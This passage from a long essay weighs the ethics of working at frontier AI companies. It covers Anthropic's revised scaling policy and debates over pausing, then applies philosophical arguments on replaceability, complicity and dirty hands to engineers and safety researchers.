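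Dickens believes that Anthropic could lawfully close because it is a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors may weigh a public purpose against profit. But its shares now trade on the stock market, and new shareholders are unlikely to welcome a closure. Dickens himself sees very little chance that any company will follow his advice.

*What if Anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities* makes the more modest proposal that Anthropic stop capabilities work for three months, put all its resources into safety, let outsiders verify this, and ask its rivals to join. The essay predicts that competitors could not catch up much in that time. It cites Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos Preview as a precedent, because that decision alarmed governments. Claudia Plattner, the head of Germany's cybersecurity agency, responded by calling for a German AI safety institute. A sceptic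 replied that a lone pause can be tried only once and has very little chance of spreading.

The German example shows that one company's restraint can get officials' attention. It is weak evidence that rivals would stop, since none did when Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview.

### When Holden Karnofsky would pause

Holden Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025, has given the most detailed reply from inside the company. In 2023 he helped the evaluation group METR develop the idea of a responsible scaling policy, and he later led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, agrees with Carlsmith that some rivals would carry on anyway, and expects companies close behind the leaders to see an opportunity if one company paused alone.

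Karnofsky's main worry is what he calls the "grey zone", a long period in which a company can no longer show that its models are safe but can't yet convince others that they are dangerous. In May 2025, Anthropic switched on stronger protections because it could no longer make a good enough case that its models posed little risk of helping people build chemical or biological weapons. More than nine months later, after a well-funded randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky expects that a company that paused in such conditions would look deluded and help its rivals raise money and recruit staff.

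He adds that an offer to slow down together is most credible when it comes from whoever is leading the race. The invented example assumed that only leaving could bring about a slowdown. If staying also had a 10% chance of doing so, the risk from staying would fall from 17% to 15.7%, and leaving would be better only if its chance of bringing about a slowdown exceeded about 27%. Dickens therefore has to show that a company would have much more influence by closing than by campaigning for a slowdown while in the lead.

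Karnofsky doesn't rule out one company pausing alone. He told an interviewer that no particular level of capability would settle the question for him. If a model could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of trying to, he would want no part in building it. If its intentions were unclear, he would ask what a pause could accomplish, which is mostly a political judgement. He has written a private document about when a pause would be warranted, but has very little confidence that anyone could turn it into a reliable rule.

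That is a reasonable account of why a rule is hard to write, but it gives outsiders nothing to check. Karnofsky's own experience also shows the danger of relying on judgement. Under the old policy, he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that Anthropic's models lacked the abilities that would trigger a pause, although he doesn't think the company made unreasonable decisions. He concludes that the rule was distorting the assessment. But the pressure came from what Anthropic stood to lose by pausing, and executives will face the same loss when they decide without a rule.

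### Did Anthropic break its promise?

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, required stricter safeguards for more dangerous capabilities. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the company's statement that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the safeguards fall behind.

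Anthropic removed that requirement in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Under the industry-wide recommendations, developers of sufficiently capable models would have to make a strong argument that catastrophic harm won't become significantly more likely. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic promises to "strive to advance" these recommendations but doesn't commit to following them alone or unconditionally. It justifies this with the race argument that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", in a passage quoted in gu-log's *Anthropic Tears Up Its Own Safety Promise* (2026).

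In place of the old requirement, Anthropic publishes a roadmap of safety goals and regular reports on its models' risks. A later revision clarified that Anthropic may still pause whenever it sees fit, though the earlier policy had seemed to require it to pause.

Karnofsky defends the change by arguing that the obligation was unrealistic. The strictest safeguards would have meant protecting models from theft by state-backed hackers, and Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of needing them within two years. He saw no way to do that without stopping development, potentially for years. He also points out that the policy always allowed for revision, including when competitors didn't make similar commitments. He thinks the policy was valuable mainly because it gave staff a public goal. For example, it pushed many departments to cooperate on making Claude harder to trick into helping with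 weapons, which he doubts they would have done otherwise.

One critic replied beneath Karnofsky's post that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. The critic had told them that security against state-backed hackers was unachievable and that Anthropic would change the standard before it had to meet it. The employees dismissed this, and the critic now regards the revision as a broken promise. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for giving people the impression that the commitment was binding. Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic abandoned commitments, but he credits it for announcing this in advance.

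The critics have the stronger case. The written policy did allow revision, but employees used it to reassure people who doubted the company, and who were entitled to rely on what they heard. This does less damage to the race argument, which requires only that Anthropic be more careful than its rivals. A company can break a promise and still meet that standard. But outsiders can't observe how a company will behave under future pressure, so they have to judge by its record. In this case, Anthropic loosened a demanding commitment before it had to meet it, and gave competition as a reason.

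### Pausing alone in 2026

Anthropic still chose to delay a model nine months after dropping the requirement to pause. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced a six-week delay so that researchers could develop new protections, including safeguards against unauthorised hacking. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reported that he might extend it if he was not satisfied with progress by January. Press accounts differ on what Anthropic delayed. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) described a pause in general release, whereas *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (ABC News, 2026) reported a delay in training. The difference matters because a company that only postpones a release can keep using the model to build its successor.

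*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic's shares jumped on news of the decision, which came amid mounting criticism of the company from AI safety advocates. But the pause was limited, like OpenAI's delay after the Hugging Face incident, so it provides little evidence of how a company would fare if it stopped for a year and gave its rivals far more time to catch up.

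A joint pause would avoid that problem, but Felstead (2026) warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that US antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, might prevent one. A pause would also be difficult to verify. Anthropic observed that a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo, and that a developer who secretly continued could take the lead.

Both difficulties are reasons to involve governments, as the employees who signed the July 2026 letter wanted. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic is preparing policy proposals on the speed of AI research, and Amodei's November announcement urged federal pauses in training. A US order could bind Anthropic's American rivals, including those that would ignore a voluntary pause, but not Moonshot, so a long halt would also need China's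 agreement.

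## Does one employee's work make a difference?

Employees can use a version of the race argument to justify their own jobs. An engineer who turns down a job at OpenAI probably won't stop the company from training its next model, because someone else will take the job. To justify accepting it, the engineer only has to believe that doing so won't make the world more dangerous, whereas Anthropic's founders had to believe that their company would make the world safer.

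Replaceability is the extent to which someone else would do the same work if a given person refused. The counterfactual effect of doing a job is the difference between what happens if a person does it and what happens if they don't. An engineer could contribute a great deal to a dangerous model and still have a counterfactual effect of zero if someone else would have done exactly the same work. Philosophers debated whether being replaceable excuses a person for doing harmful work long before AI companies existed, usually using weapons or pollution as the example.

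### "If I don't do it, someone else will"

In "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (1975; Polish translation, Glover, 2003), the British philosopher Jonathan Glover imagined a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist admits that it would be better if the country did no such research, but points out, truthfully, that someone else will do it if he doesn't. Hardly anyone would accept this excuse from a contract killer, but Glover thought that people who judge acts by their consequences would find it very hard to refute.

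He distinguished it from the excuse that one person's part is too small to matter. Sometimes it is too small, as with one vote in an election that a candidate wins by thousands. But many harms build up gradually. If someone runs an electric heater during a power shortage, everyone's blackout might last a hundredth of a second longer. Nobody notices the difference from one heater, but each extra heater adds to it.

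Futility Closet's *Bean Counting* (2013) retells an example in which a hundred armed bandits raid a village where a hundred people are eating lunch, and each bandit takes one villager's plate. A week later the bandits have moral qualms, so each takes a single bean from every plate. Each plate holds a hundred beans, so the villagers lose their whole lunch again. The bandits still leave "pleased to have done no harm", since no villager could notice the loss of one bean. Glover concluded that we should divide such harm among the people who cause it, so that if a hundred acts together do noticeable harm, each does a hundredth of it.

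An engineer at a large AI company is often in the bandits' position. No customer could tell which of a model's abilities came from one person's month of work, but the work still adds its share. But if one bandit stays at home and another eats his beans as well, the villagers still go hungry, so dividing up the harm doesn't answer the weapons scientist's argument that someone else would do the job.

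Glover therefore looked at the side effects of taking the weapons job. A scientist who chooses work for its social value could probably find something more useful to do than the other candidates would, since they may not choose their work that way. Accepting the job makes weapons research a little more respectable among colleagues, while refusing on principle makes it a little less so and leaves the scientist free to campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. Someone might instead take the job and work as slowly as possible, but that would mean deceiving colleagues for years, which may make it hard to stay honest elsewhere.

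Some side effects reinforce themselves. When people stop buying a currency, confidence in it falls and even fewer people buy it. Refusals to work for a company might spread in a similar way, but Glover warned that we often can't tell where such a spiral will begin or how fast it will move.

He thought side effects could sometimes favor taking the job, as they might for a scientist with little influence, a large family and no other prospects. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021) explains that, on his view, an act is not wrong if it would make no difference even after counting all its side effects. He also rejected the reply "What if everyone did that?" because the accurate question is what would happen if everyone took such a job when an equally qualified person would otherwise take it. The answer is much the same as for one person.

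### Harm that many people do together

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, objected to judging acts only one at a time. Suppose two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed him. Neither shooter changes the outcome, so if only the difference each one makes matters, neither has done wrong, which is absurd. Parfit argued that an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people, even if it harms nobody by itself.

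Parfit defended counterfactual reasoning in the same chapter. In his example, four people are enough to rescue a hundred trapped miners, and a fifth could either join them or save ten other people elsewhere. If the fifth joined and each rescuer claimed an equal share of the hundred lives, the fifth would count as saving twenty. But the miners would have survived without the fifth's help, and the ten others would die.

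Work on a large engineering team resembles the shooting. Suppose a company has a few more engineers than it needs to finish a model on time. Each can truthfully say, "The model would have been ready without me," but together they built it. The view in *Reasons and Persons* implies that this excuses none of them. The example fits a job offer less well, because both gunmen fire, whereas the candidate who comes second does none of the work.

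A few years later, in an unpublished draft called *What We Together Do* (Parfit, 1988), he withdrew the appeal to groups and wrote that "the mistake was mine". He now thought the effects of single acts were enough, provided we separate what a person should do given all the facts from what they should do given the available evidence. Two gunmen who don't know about each other are each to blame for attempting murder. If they agree beforehand to fire, each is to blame for making it more likely that the other will. Sometimes a person expects a harm to happen anyway because too many others are contributing to it. Parfit thought this person should still hold back if doing so requires no sacrifice and there is even a slight chance that enough others will hold back too.

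The 1988 view fits a job offer better. An engineer who accepts a job rarely knows that someone else would have taken it and done it equally well. The engineer has to estimate how likely that is, and the excuse that someone else would have done the work gets weaker as the chance that the job would have stayed unfilled rises.

Very small chances also matter when the stakes are high. Parfit argued that a nuclear engineer should not ignore a one-in-a-million chance of killing a million people. With eight billion people at risk, an employee whose work raises the chance of human extinction by one in a million adds 8,000 expected deaths. Nobody could detect such a small change, so an employee's failure to notice any effect is no evidence that the effect is negligible.

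### Taking a harmful job to do good

*Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (MacAskill, 2013) applied this reasoning to careers. MacAskill, a philosopher who co-founded the careers charity 80,000 Hours, described a graduate, Sophie, who could save ten lives a week by working for a charity. If she turned the job down, the charity would hire someone who would save nine, so her taking it would save only one extra life a week. MacAskill argued that she would usually do more good by taking a well-paid job and giving away much of her salary, because whoever would otherwise have that job would probably give very little.

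He then extended the argument to jobs that do harm. Suppose Sophie becomes an engineer at a petrochemical company and donates her earnings. The company's emissions harm people, but it would have hired someone else if she had refused. If she causes no more emissions than that person would have, nobody is worse off and the people who benefit from her donations are better off. Even the victims of climate change, if they understood all this, would ask her to take the job. His example is Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis, deliberately less efficiently than someone else would have, and used the money to save 1,200 Jews.

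An engineer who thinks AI is dangerous will struggle to meet the condition of doing no more harm than a replacement. Companies try to hire the most productive candidate, and in capabilities work a more productive engineer adds more to the danger. Copying Schindler would mean doing the job badly on purpose, with all the deception that Glover warned about. MacAskill says a person can be right to take a job even if they would do more harm than a replacement, but only if the harm is an unintended side effect and the good is much greater. He doesn't defend becoming a contract killer or a drug dealer to give the money away.

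The same reasoning reduces the credit people can take for safety work. If the next candidate would have been 90% as useful, a safety researcher adds only the other 10%. An employee who excuses their capabilities work by saying someone else would have done it can't then claim full credit for a later safety project.

### How replaceable is an engineer?

In an invented example, an engineer would add 1 unit of progress to a company's models, and the next candidate would add 0.85. There is a 40% chance that the company would find nobody suitable and leave the post empty. In that case everything the engineer does is extra. If the company would have hired the next candidate, only 0.15 is extra. The expected counterfactual effect is therefore

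0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.49.

Someone else would probably have done the engineer's job, but about half of the engineer's contribution would not have happened otherwise, so the likelihood of a replacement excuses only about half of any harm.

The answer depends heavily on how scarce the engineer's skills are, as these invented figures show:

| Type of post | Chance it stays empty | Next candidate's contribution | Counterfactual effect |
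|---|---|---|---|
| Many applicants of similar ability | 5% | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| The engineer in the example | 40% | 0.85 | 0.49 |
| A rare specialist | 80% | 0.60 | 0.88 |

The excuse that someone else would do the work is weakest for the people AI companies compete hardest to hire. Someone who resigns after several years also tends to leave a bigger gap than a candidate who declines an offer, because a replacement needs time to learn the work.

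Comparing two candidates is still too simple. As Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, pointed out, each hire sets off a chain of replacements. The candidate who misses out takes another job, which someone else might have had. Suppose that this candidate has an even chance of joining a rival AI company that would otherwise have left its own post empty. When the engineer accepts, the industry then gains

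0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × (0.15 + 0.5 × 0.85) = 0.745.

The figure has risen from about a half to about three quarters. The higher figure is the relevant one for someone who fears what the industry as a whole is building. But because of the chain, an engineer who turns down OpenAI and does the same work at Google DeepMind may have changed almost nothing.

As Effective Altruism Concepts notes, economists study such questions using the elasticity of labour, which is roughly how much employers and workers respond to changes in pay. One more applicant means more work gets done if a company would hire every good engineer it could find, but makes little difference if it has a fixed number of posts and plenty of good applicants. Applicants can't look up these elasticities, but 80,000 Hours' *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) advises them to ask a potential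 employer what it would do if it couldn't hire them.

### What 80,000 Hours advises

80,000 Hours acknowledged in that title that its earlier advice had overstated the importance of replaceability. By 2015 it thought that someone who suits a job well is probably not very replaceable. Anyone who claims that a job has little impact because others would do it should support this with a detailed analysis, like the one the charity once did for doctors.

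80,000 Hours took the same view of AI in *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023). A job offer is a reason to think that the person would do the work better than the next candidate, which is bad if the work is harmful. High salaries and rapid hiring suggest that the companies are short of talent. 80,000 Hours also thinks replaceability is usually too hard to model to deserve much weight.

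The shortage of talent is the most persuasive of these points. A job offer may show only that someone is slightly better than the runner-up, but if companies are short of people, an extra engineer increases the total amount of work they do. The review also argues that there is a strong common-sense moral case for not doing harmful work oneself, even if it would get done anyway. The philosopher Bernard Williams made a similar point with his story of George, a chemist offered a job in a weapons factory.

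As a rule of thumb, 80,000 Hours advises against work that mainly speeds up progress towards transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change the world profoundly. It thinks the great majority of jobs at frontier AI companies have this effect, including jobs in marketing, fundraising and human resources. It makes an exception for people who trust the company's leadership enough to feel very good about helping it succeed.

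The main exceptions are jobs aimed directly at reducing catastrophic risks, such as alignment research, security, and writing a company's policies for releasing models. 80,000 Hours also says that helping an unusually responsible company move faster could be good, and that faster AI progress in general might have some benefit. If AI arrives later, there may be far more computing power to run it, so dangerous systems could appear more suddenly and leave people less time to adapt.

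A more doubtful exception is capabilities work as training for a later career in safety. An anonymous adviser quoted in the review said that about 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, in 2021, and argued that one more researcher would hardly speed up the field, while the skills and influence gained could matter far more. 80,000 Hours is wary of this reasoning because people can use it to justify unethical actions, but doesn't rule it out.

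The example of the bean bandits is also a reason for caution, because a small share of a large harm can still be large. If the whole field's work raised the risk of extinction by one percentage point, a six-thousandth of that increase would amount to more than 13,000 expected deaths. The later safety career might still outweigh this, but it would have to do a great deal of good.

When 80,000 Hours substantially revised the review in August 2024, events had made it more concerned about these jobs. It thought that further training of an existing model, or building applications with it, was less likely to speed up transformative AI than training larger models. That judgement has held up poorly. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which it had trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering, and companies have since made much of their progress this way. An engineer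 who does this kind of training now should probably treat it as work that the rule forbids.

### Does safety work speed up AI?

Safety researchers inside a company have expert colleagues, more computing power and better experimental tools than most outsiders, as well as the access to frontier models that Anthropic's founders wanted. 80,000 Hours reports that these jobs can be very hard to fill, because they require considerable skill, sometimes many years of experience, and a good understanding of the risks. By the arithmetic above, a suitable person therefore has a large counterfactual effect. A small team's work can also influence other companies. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, for example, seems to have influenced OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write similar policies.

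Others think this work does more harm than good. Remmelt Ellen, in *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research*, argues that methods for inspecting and aligning models also help engineers turn them into products, and that research on dangerous abilities can give other researchers ideas for building them. Managers can also move safety staff to work they never agreed to do. Ellen doubts that safety researchers can ever catch up with colleagues who keep making models more complex and connecting them to more of the outside world.

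Even safety work that achieves nothing technically can help a company by making a dangerous enterprise look acceptable, which is called safety-washing. According to Ellen, a company that looks serious about safety can more easily recruit idealistic capabilities researchers, lobby politicians and sell to consumers.

A defender replied under the essay that if a worried researcher refuses the job, the company will just hire someone less skilled and less motivated. The company would go on safety-washing almost as effectively, with fewer people inside who took the danger seriously. The defender thought even capabilities jobs were probably worth taking, because engineers may see more of what a company is building, and managers can't dismiss their warnings as easily as a safety specialist's.

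This defence is reasonable for people with unusual skill or determination but poor for the average applicant, because if the replacement would be almost as good, the applicant adds little safety as well as little harm. It is weaker still for capabilities jobs, where the defender simply assumes that someone else would do the work about as well.

Ellen objects to considering one person at a time. If 80,000 Hours and similar organisations stopped recommending these jobs, a whole community might start to see the work as harmful and try to restrict it. Ellen would rather see less talented people take the jobs. 80,000 Hours replied that it didn't consider the safety research harmful overall, and that even some non-safety jobs at these companies could be the best career step for some readers. Ellen answered that people could apply through its job board without seeing its warnings.

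Ellen has the better argument here. A single applicant can say that refusing a job would change very little, but an organisation that steers many applicants can't, because its advice affects how many people the companies can choose from and how respectable the jobs look. It therefore needs stronger reasons for listing a job than an applicant needs for taking it.

### The case of reinforcement learning from human feedback

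The best test case for this dispute is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which AI companies use to make models do what people want. A language model first learns to predict text, which doesn't make it helpful. People then compare pairs of its answers and choose the better one from each pair. Developers use these choices to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers people will prefer. Finally, they adjust the language model so that the reward model scores its answers more highly.

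The method made models more useful as well as easier to control. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred a model trained this way to the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. OpenAI used the same method for ChatGPT, released that November, and ChatGPT's success drew enormous investment into the industry.

80,000 Hours accepts much of the critics' case here. It says the method helps control models but has arguably sped up the field, leaving less time to deal with the risks. It guesses that a lot of alignment research still reduces risk overall, but says the question of which research does this is very controversial.

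Whether the method reduced the risk overall depends on how much safer it made AI and how much sooner it brought dangerous systems, and nobody has good estimates of either. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it lowers the chance of catastrophe by 0.5 percentage points, but that each month of lost preparation adds 0.1 points. Bringing dangerous AI forward by three months would then leave the risk 0.2 points lower overall, while bringing it forward by six months would leave it 0.1 points higher.

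Replaceability matters here too. Companies had strong commercial reasons to make their models follow instructions, so product teams would probably have found a similar method before long. If that would have taken another year, the original researchers deserve credit for at most a year of better-controlled models and blame for at most a year of acceleration.

The method is also limited as a safety measure because it rewards answers that people rate highly, which makes it least reliable when people can't tell whether an answer is good. The systems that Hubinger and Marks fear pose this problem. The method clearly benefits today's chatbots, but it is doubtful that it would do the same for superintelligence, and the extra investment has brought both closer. On that evidence, its commercial effect is better established than any reduction in the risk of extinction.

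Other safety work may do more good than reinforcement learning from human feedback, because that technique contributes unusually directly to the product. Almost every customer wants a model that follows instructions, but few would pay extra for one that is hard to steal. 80,000 Hours guesses that securing powerful models does good no matter how irresponsible the company is. Studying whether a model is hiding its intentions also has less obvious commercial value, although a company can still use the results to justify a release.

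If a company would pay for a project even without any safety benefit, someone will probably do the work anyway, and it may well speed up AI. A researcher is likely to add more to safety through projects that managers would otherwise neglect. Researchers can do some of these outside frontier AI companies. 80,000 Hours recommends government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute and non-profit groups such as METR, though government bodies pay less and outsiders often can't use the most powerful models.

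## Complicity and personal integrity

Suppose an engineer is replaceable, so that turning down a job at a frontier AI company would change nothing. Many people would still feel uneasy about accepting the job, though they might struggle to say why. Carlsmith left much the same problem unresolved when he joined Anthropic. His intuition was that some people are right to work inside a harmful institution, but he had no argument for it. Philosophers who think taking part can be wrong in itself have tried to explain the unease.

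### George the chemist

In *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), J. J. C. Smart defends the view that only an act's consequences make it right or wrong, and Bernard Williams attacks it. One of Williams's examples is George, who has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find work. His health is poor, his wife has to support the family, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological warfare.

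George opposes such weapons. The older man replies that the laboratory will carry on without him, and that the job would go to another young chemist who has no scruples and would probably push the research along faster. The older man wants George to have the job partly because this rival alarms him.

A utilitarian will say George should obviously accept, because his family will be better off and the research will go more slowly. Williams thought this was the wrong answer. He rejected what he called negative responsibility, the doctrine that people are as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do. If George refuses and the rival speeds up the research, George is responsible for the result under this doctrine. But the rival acts on his own intentions, and George's refusal only gives him the opportunity. Williams thought each of us is specially responsible for our own actions.

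He connected this with integrity. People can give up some projects without much loss when other people's interests outweigh them. Others are commitments on which they have built their lives, such as a cause or a hatred of cruelty. A consistent utilitarian has to treat even these as one source of satisfaction among many, and to abandon them whenever other people's behaviour means that doing so would produce more satisfaction overall. George would have to set aside his opposition to chemical weapons because a stranger is keen to work on them. Williams called this an attack on a person's integrity "in the most literal sense", because it separates people's actions from their convictions.

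The usual reply is that George is squeamish and puts his clean conscience ahead of other people's lives. Williams answered that this charge works only on someone who already regards moral feelings as unpleasant experiences to be weighed against other things. George's reluctance expresses a belief that the job is wrong, and calling him squeamish doesn't settle whether that belief is true. Smart, in his half of the book, accuses people of "rule worship" when they keep to a generally useful rule even though breaking it would do more good, and he could say the same of George.

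A consequentialist can also argue that if George wants to end chemical weapons, he would serve that cause by taking the job and doing it slowly. He has a reason to refuse only if he is committed to staying out of the work himself, and the people those weapons might kill could fairly ask why that matters so much.

Williams conceded part of this in a second example. Jim, who is on a botanical expedition in South America, comes across soldiers about to shoot twenty villagers. The captain offers to free nineteen of them if Jim shoots one. Williams thought Jim should probably accept, although he denied that this was obvious. So integrity can give way when enough lives are at stake.

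People who work on safety at AI companies tend to see themselves as Jim. They would rather not take part, but lives may depend on it. However, Jim knows what will happen if he refuses, and the villagers are begging him to accept, whereas a safety researcher has to guess at the effect of staying, and the public has not asked them to stay. An engineer who makes models more powerful is closer to George, but usually has other job offers and so does not face his hardships.

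Glover considered the side effects of taking a weapons job, but Williams gave them little weight. He thought George was too obscure for his choice to influence anyone. A well-known AI researcher is more likely to influence others, so even a utilitarian might think the researcher has a reason to refuse that George lacked.

Integrity can also be a reason to stay. Someone who has spent ten years trying to make AI safe may feel that leaving would betray that work, and someone who has wanted to build superintelligence since childhood has a deep commitment too. Williams gives people a reason not to let a calculation overrule their convictions, but they still need another reason to think that building AI is wrong.

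### What people do together

The philosopher Christopher Kutz offered such a reason in *Complicity* (2000). He holds that people who intentionally take part in a wrong are accountable for what the group does, "independently of the actual difference I make". Pauer-Studer, in *Complicity and Conditions of Agency* (2018), explains that this view conflicts with the common assumptions that people are accountable for a harm only if they made a difference to it, and only for what they control.

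Kutz starts with harmless cases, such as a picnic for which one person buys wine and another buys cheese. The plan to have a picnic explains both purchases. Each person has what Kutz calls a participatory intention, an intention to do one's part in something a group does. Afterwards each can truthfully say "we had a picnic". Kutz thinks that people share authorship of a collective wrong in the same way.

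Kutz's best-known example is the bombing of Dresden in 1945. A member of one bomber crew might truthfully say he had no effect on the number of people killed. According to *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*, the crewman still has a permanent moral connection to the firestorm that someone who stayed at home in Iowa does not have. He owes regret, memory and self-scrutiny, and there would be something wrong with him if he didn't care. Parfit once held a similar view about groups but withdrew it because he came to think the effects of single acts were enough. Kutz's version doesn't depend on effects, so Parfit's reason doesn't apply to it.

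Employees often say that they do a narrow job and have nothing to do with the rest of the business. Kutz imagines an engineer who designs control modules for a large company and has reason to believe that some of them go into making land mines. The engineer may disapprove but keeps working with the company, which Kutz thinks is enough for complicity. In another example, Miriam is a pacifist who works in a university laboratory on technology that will probably end up in weapons. The US Defense Department pays for the research, but she says that she only works in the lab. Kutz replies that her work makes sense only as part of the larger project, and that she must at some level know this.

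Pauer-Studer thinks that last step depends too much on psychology, because some people deceive themselves well enough to keep the two things apart without discomfort. She would ask whether Miriam's description of her job is coherent given the aims and rules of the institution she works in, whatever Miriam feels about it.

Her version is more useful for AI companies, where sincere people disagree about what they are part of. For example, an employee who tests models for dangerous abilities may sincerely say, "I only do safety," but the tests also help the company release its models, so that description leaves out part of the job.

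That makes the tester one of the people who can say "we released this model", but it doesn't show that releasing it was wrong. If Carlsmith is right that Anthropic makes the world safer, the tester may share in something good, although Hansson's objection about imposing risks on people who gain nothing from them could still apply. Kutz's principle removes the excuse that the harm would have happened anyway, but it doesn't establish that there was a wrong to take part in, which critics of AI companies sometimes assume.

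### Degrees of complicity

The principle also does little to distinguish a cook in the company canteen from the chief scientist. In *On Complicity and Compromise*, Lepora and Goodin (2013) tried to work out how much blame each kind of contributor deserves. Chiara Lepora has worked for the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières, and Robert Goodin is a philosopher. Their book draws on the experience of providing emergency medicine in conflict zones, where aid can also help combatants.

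The short summary *On complicity and compromise* (2017) defines complicity more narrowly than Kutz does, as a contribution, actual or potential, to a wrong that someone else commits. People who commit the wrong together are "co-principals", and each bears full responsibility for it. An accomplice need only contribute knowingly, and doesn't have to share the wrongdoer's aims or join in a common plan. An act that could never have made any difference is not complicity.

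A replaceable engineer still contributes, because Lepora and Goodin also count contributions that would have been necessary on some possible course of events. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, an unofficial account of their book, gives the example of a back-up assassin who turns out not to be needed but still contributed, because the main assassin might have missed. Similarly, an AI company might have failed to find another engineer, so being replaceable makes an engineer's contribution smaller but doesn't eliminate it.

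Blame then depends on four factors:

- how bad the main wrong is;
- how responsible the contributor is, which depends on whether they acted voluntarily and whether they knew, or should have known, that they were contributing and that it was wrong;
- how much they contributed, which depends among other things on how essential their part was, how close it came to the harm and whether anyone could undo it;
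- how far they shared the wrongdoer's purpose.

In the book, Lepora and Goodin call blame a "function of" these four things and add that someone with no responsibility deserves no blame. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* gives the function as

blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose).

A bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint contributes to the robbery but is not to blame for it, because the teller did not act voluntarily. A contributor who hates the enterprise can still be to blame, because blame does not require sharing its purpose.

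Oddly, badness doesn't appear in the equation's second product, so an eager accomplice to a petty fraud gets as much extra blame for eagerness as an eager accomplice to a massacre. No one knows how to measure the factors, either. The equation is safer to use for comparing people who contribute to the same wrong.

Suppose that an AI company wrongs the public by training a model that might cause a catastrophe. Three of its employees contribute. An engineer runs pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. A safety researcher studies whether the model hides its intentions. A recruiter hires technical staff. With badness set at 1, and invented figures between 0 and 1 for everything else, the equation gives:

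| Employee | Responsibility | Contribution | Shared purpose | Blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining engineer | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.99 |
| Recruiter | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.48 |
| Safety researcher | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.30 |

Nobody at the company wants a catastrophe, so the purpose they might share is to build a stronger model despite the danger. The engineer is keen on that, knows about the warnings, and works close to the harm. The recruiter knows less and is further away, but might hire a dozen engineers a year, some of whom would otherwise have stayed out of AI. The safety researcher scores highest for responsibility, because nobody understands the danger better, and gets the least blame only because the work adds little to the danger and the researcher would rather the company slowed down. If the company needed the research to release the model, the researcher's contribution might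 rise to 0.6, which would raise the blame to 0.70, well above the recruiter's.

The table may also understate the engineer's responsibility. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* classes consultants as co-principals when they customise and install a database so that an oppressive regime can track innocent people. If training the model is the wrong, the engineer who runs the training is committing it, and a formula for accomplices no longer applies. The engineer would share full responsibility with the executives who ordered the work.

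These figures measure blame without accounting for whether the contribution was justified. Lepora and Goodin think it sometimes is. An aid worker who supplies a warlord to reach starving people may be choosing the lesser evil, but Lepora and Goodin would still call it an evil. A safety researcher who believes staying saves lives could accept the same description of their choice.

### Dirty hands

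The problem of dirty hands is the idea that a person can do the right thing and still be guilty of a wrong. Walzer (1973), a political theorist, named it after a play by Jean-Paul Sartre. In *Political Action*, he imagines a politician who wins office by promising to end a colonial war. Rebels have hidden bombs, set to go off within a day, in apartment buildings around the colonial capital, and the politician's side has captured a rebel leader who probably knows where they are. The politician believes that torture is always wrong, but orders it anyway. Walzer thinks that this may be the right decision and that the politician is still guilty.

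Utilitarians think it is confused to say that someone can be guilty of an act that was right. Some of them add that guilty feelings are useful because they stop people from breaking good rules too easily. Walzer replied that the more fully people accept this explanation of their guilt, the less likely they are to feel it. He thought a moral rule still applies after someone has overridden it for good reasons, which is why people who do so make excuses and seldom feel proud.

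Officers sometimes load a few of a firing squad's rifles with blanks so that no member knows whether he killed the prisoner. Walzer saw nothing wrong with this if the men believe the execution is just. But suppose one of them thinks the prisoner is innocent and takes part anyway, for some overriding reason. If the blanks comfort him, he can't have been serious about the prisoner's innocence. Replaceability can comfort an engineer in the same way. If she thinks building frontier AI wrongs the public, but feels better because someone else would have done it, she should wonder how serious that belief is.

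On Walzer's view, people who think the work is wrong but stay would have to admit to a particular wrong, which is more than saying that the situation is difficult. Carlsmith comes close when he writes that everyone at Anthropic should face the possibility that the company will cause human extinction. Those who stay would also have to override the rule rarely and reluctantly, which is hard in a job that requires overriding it every working day.

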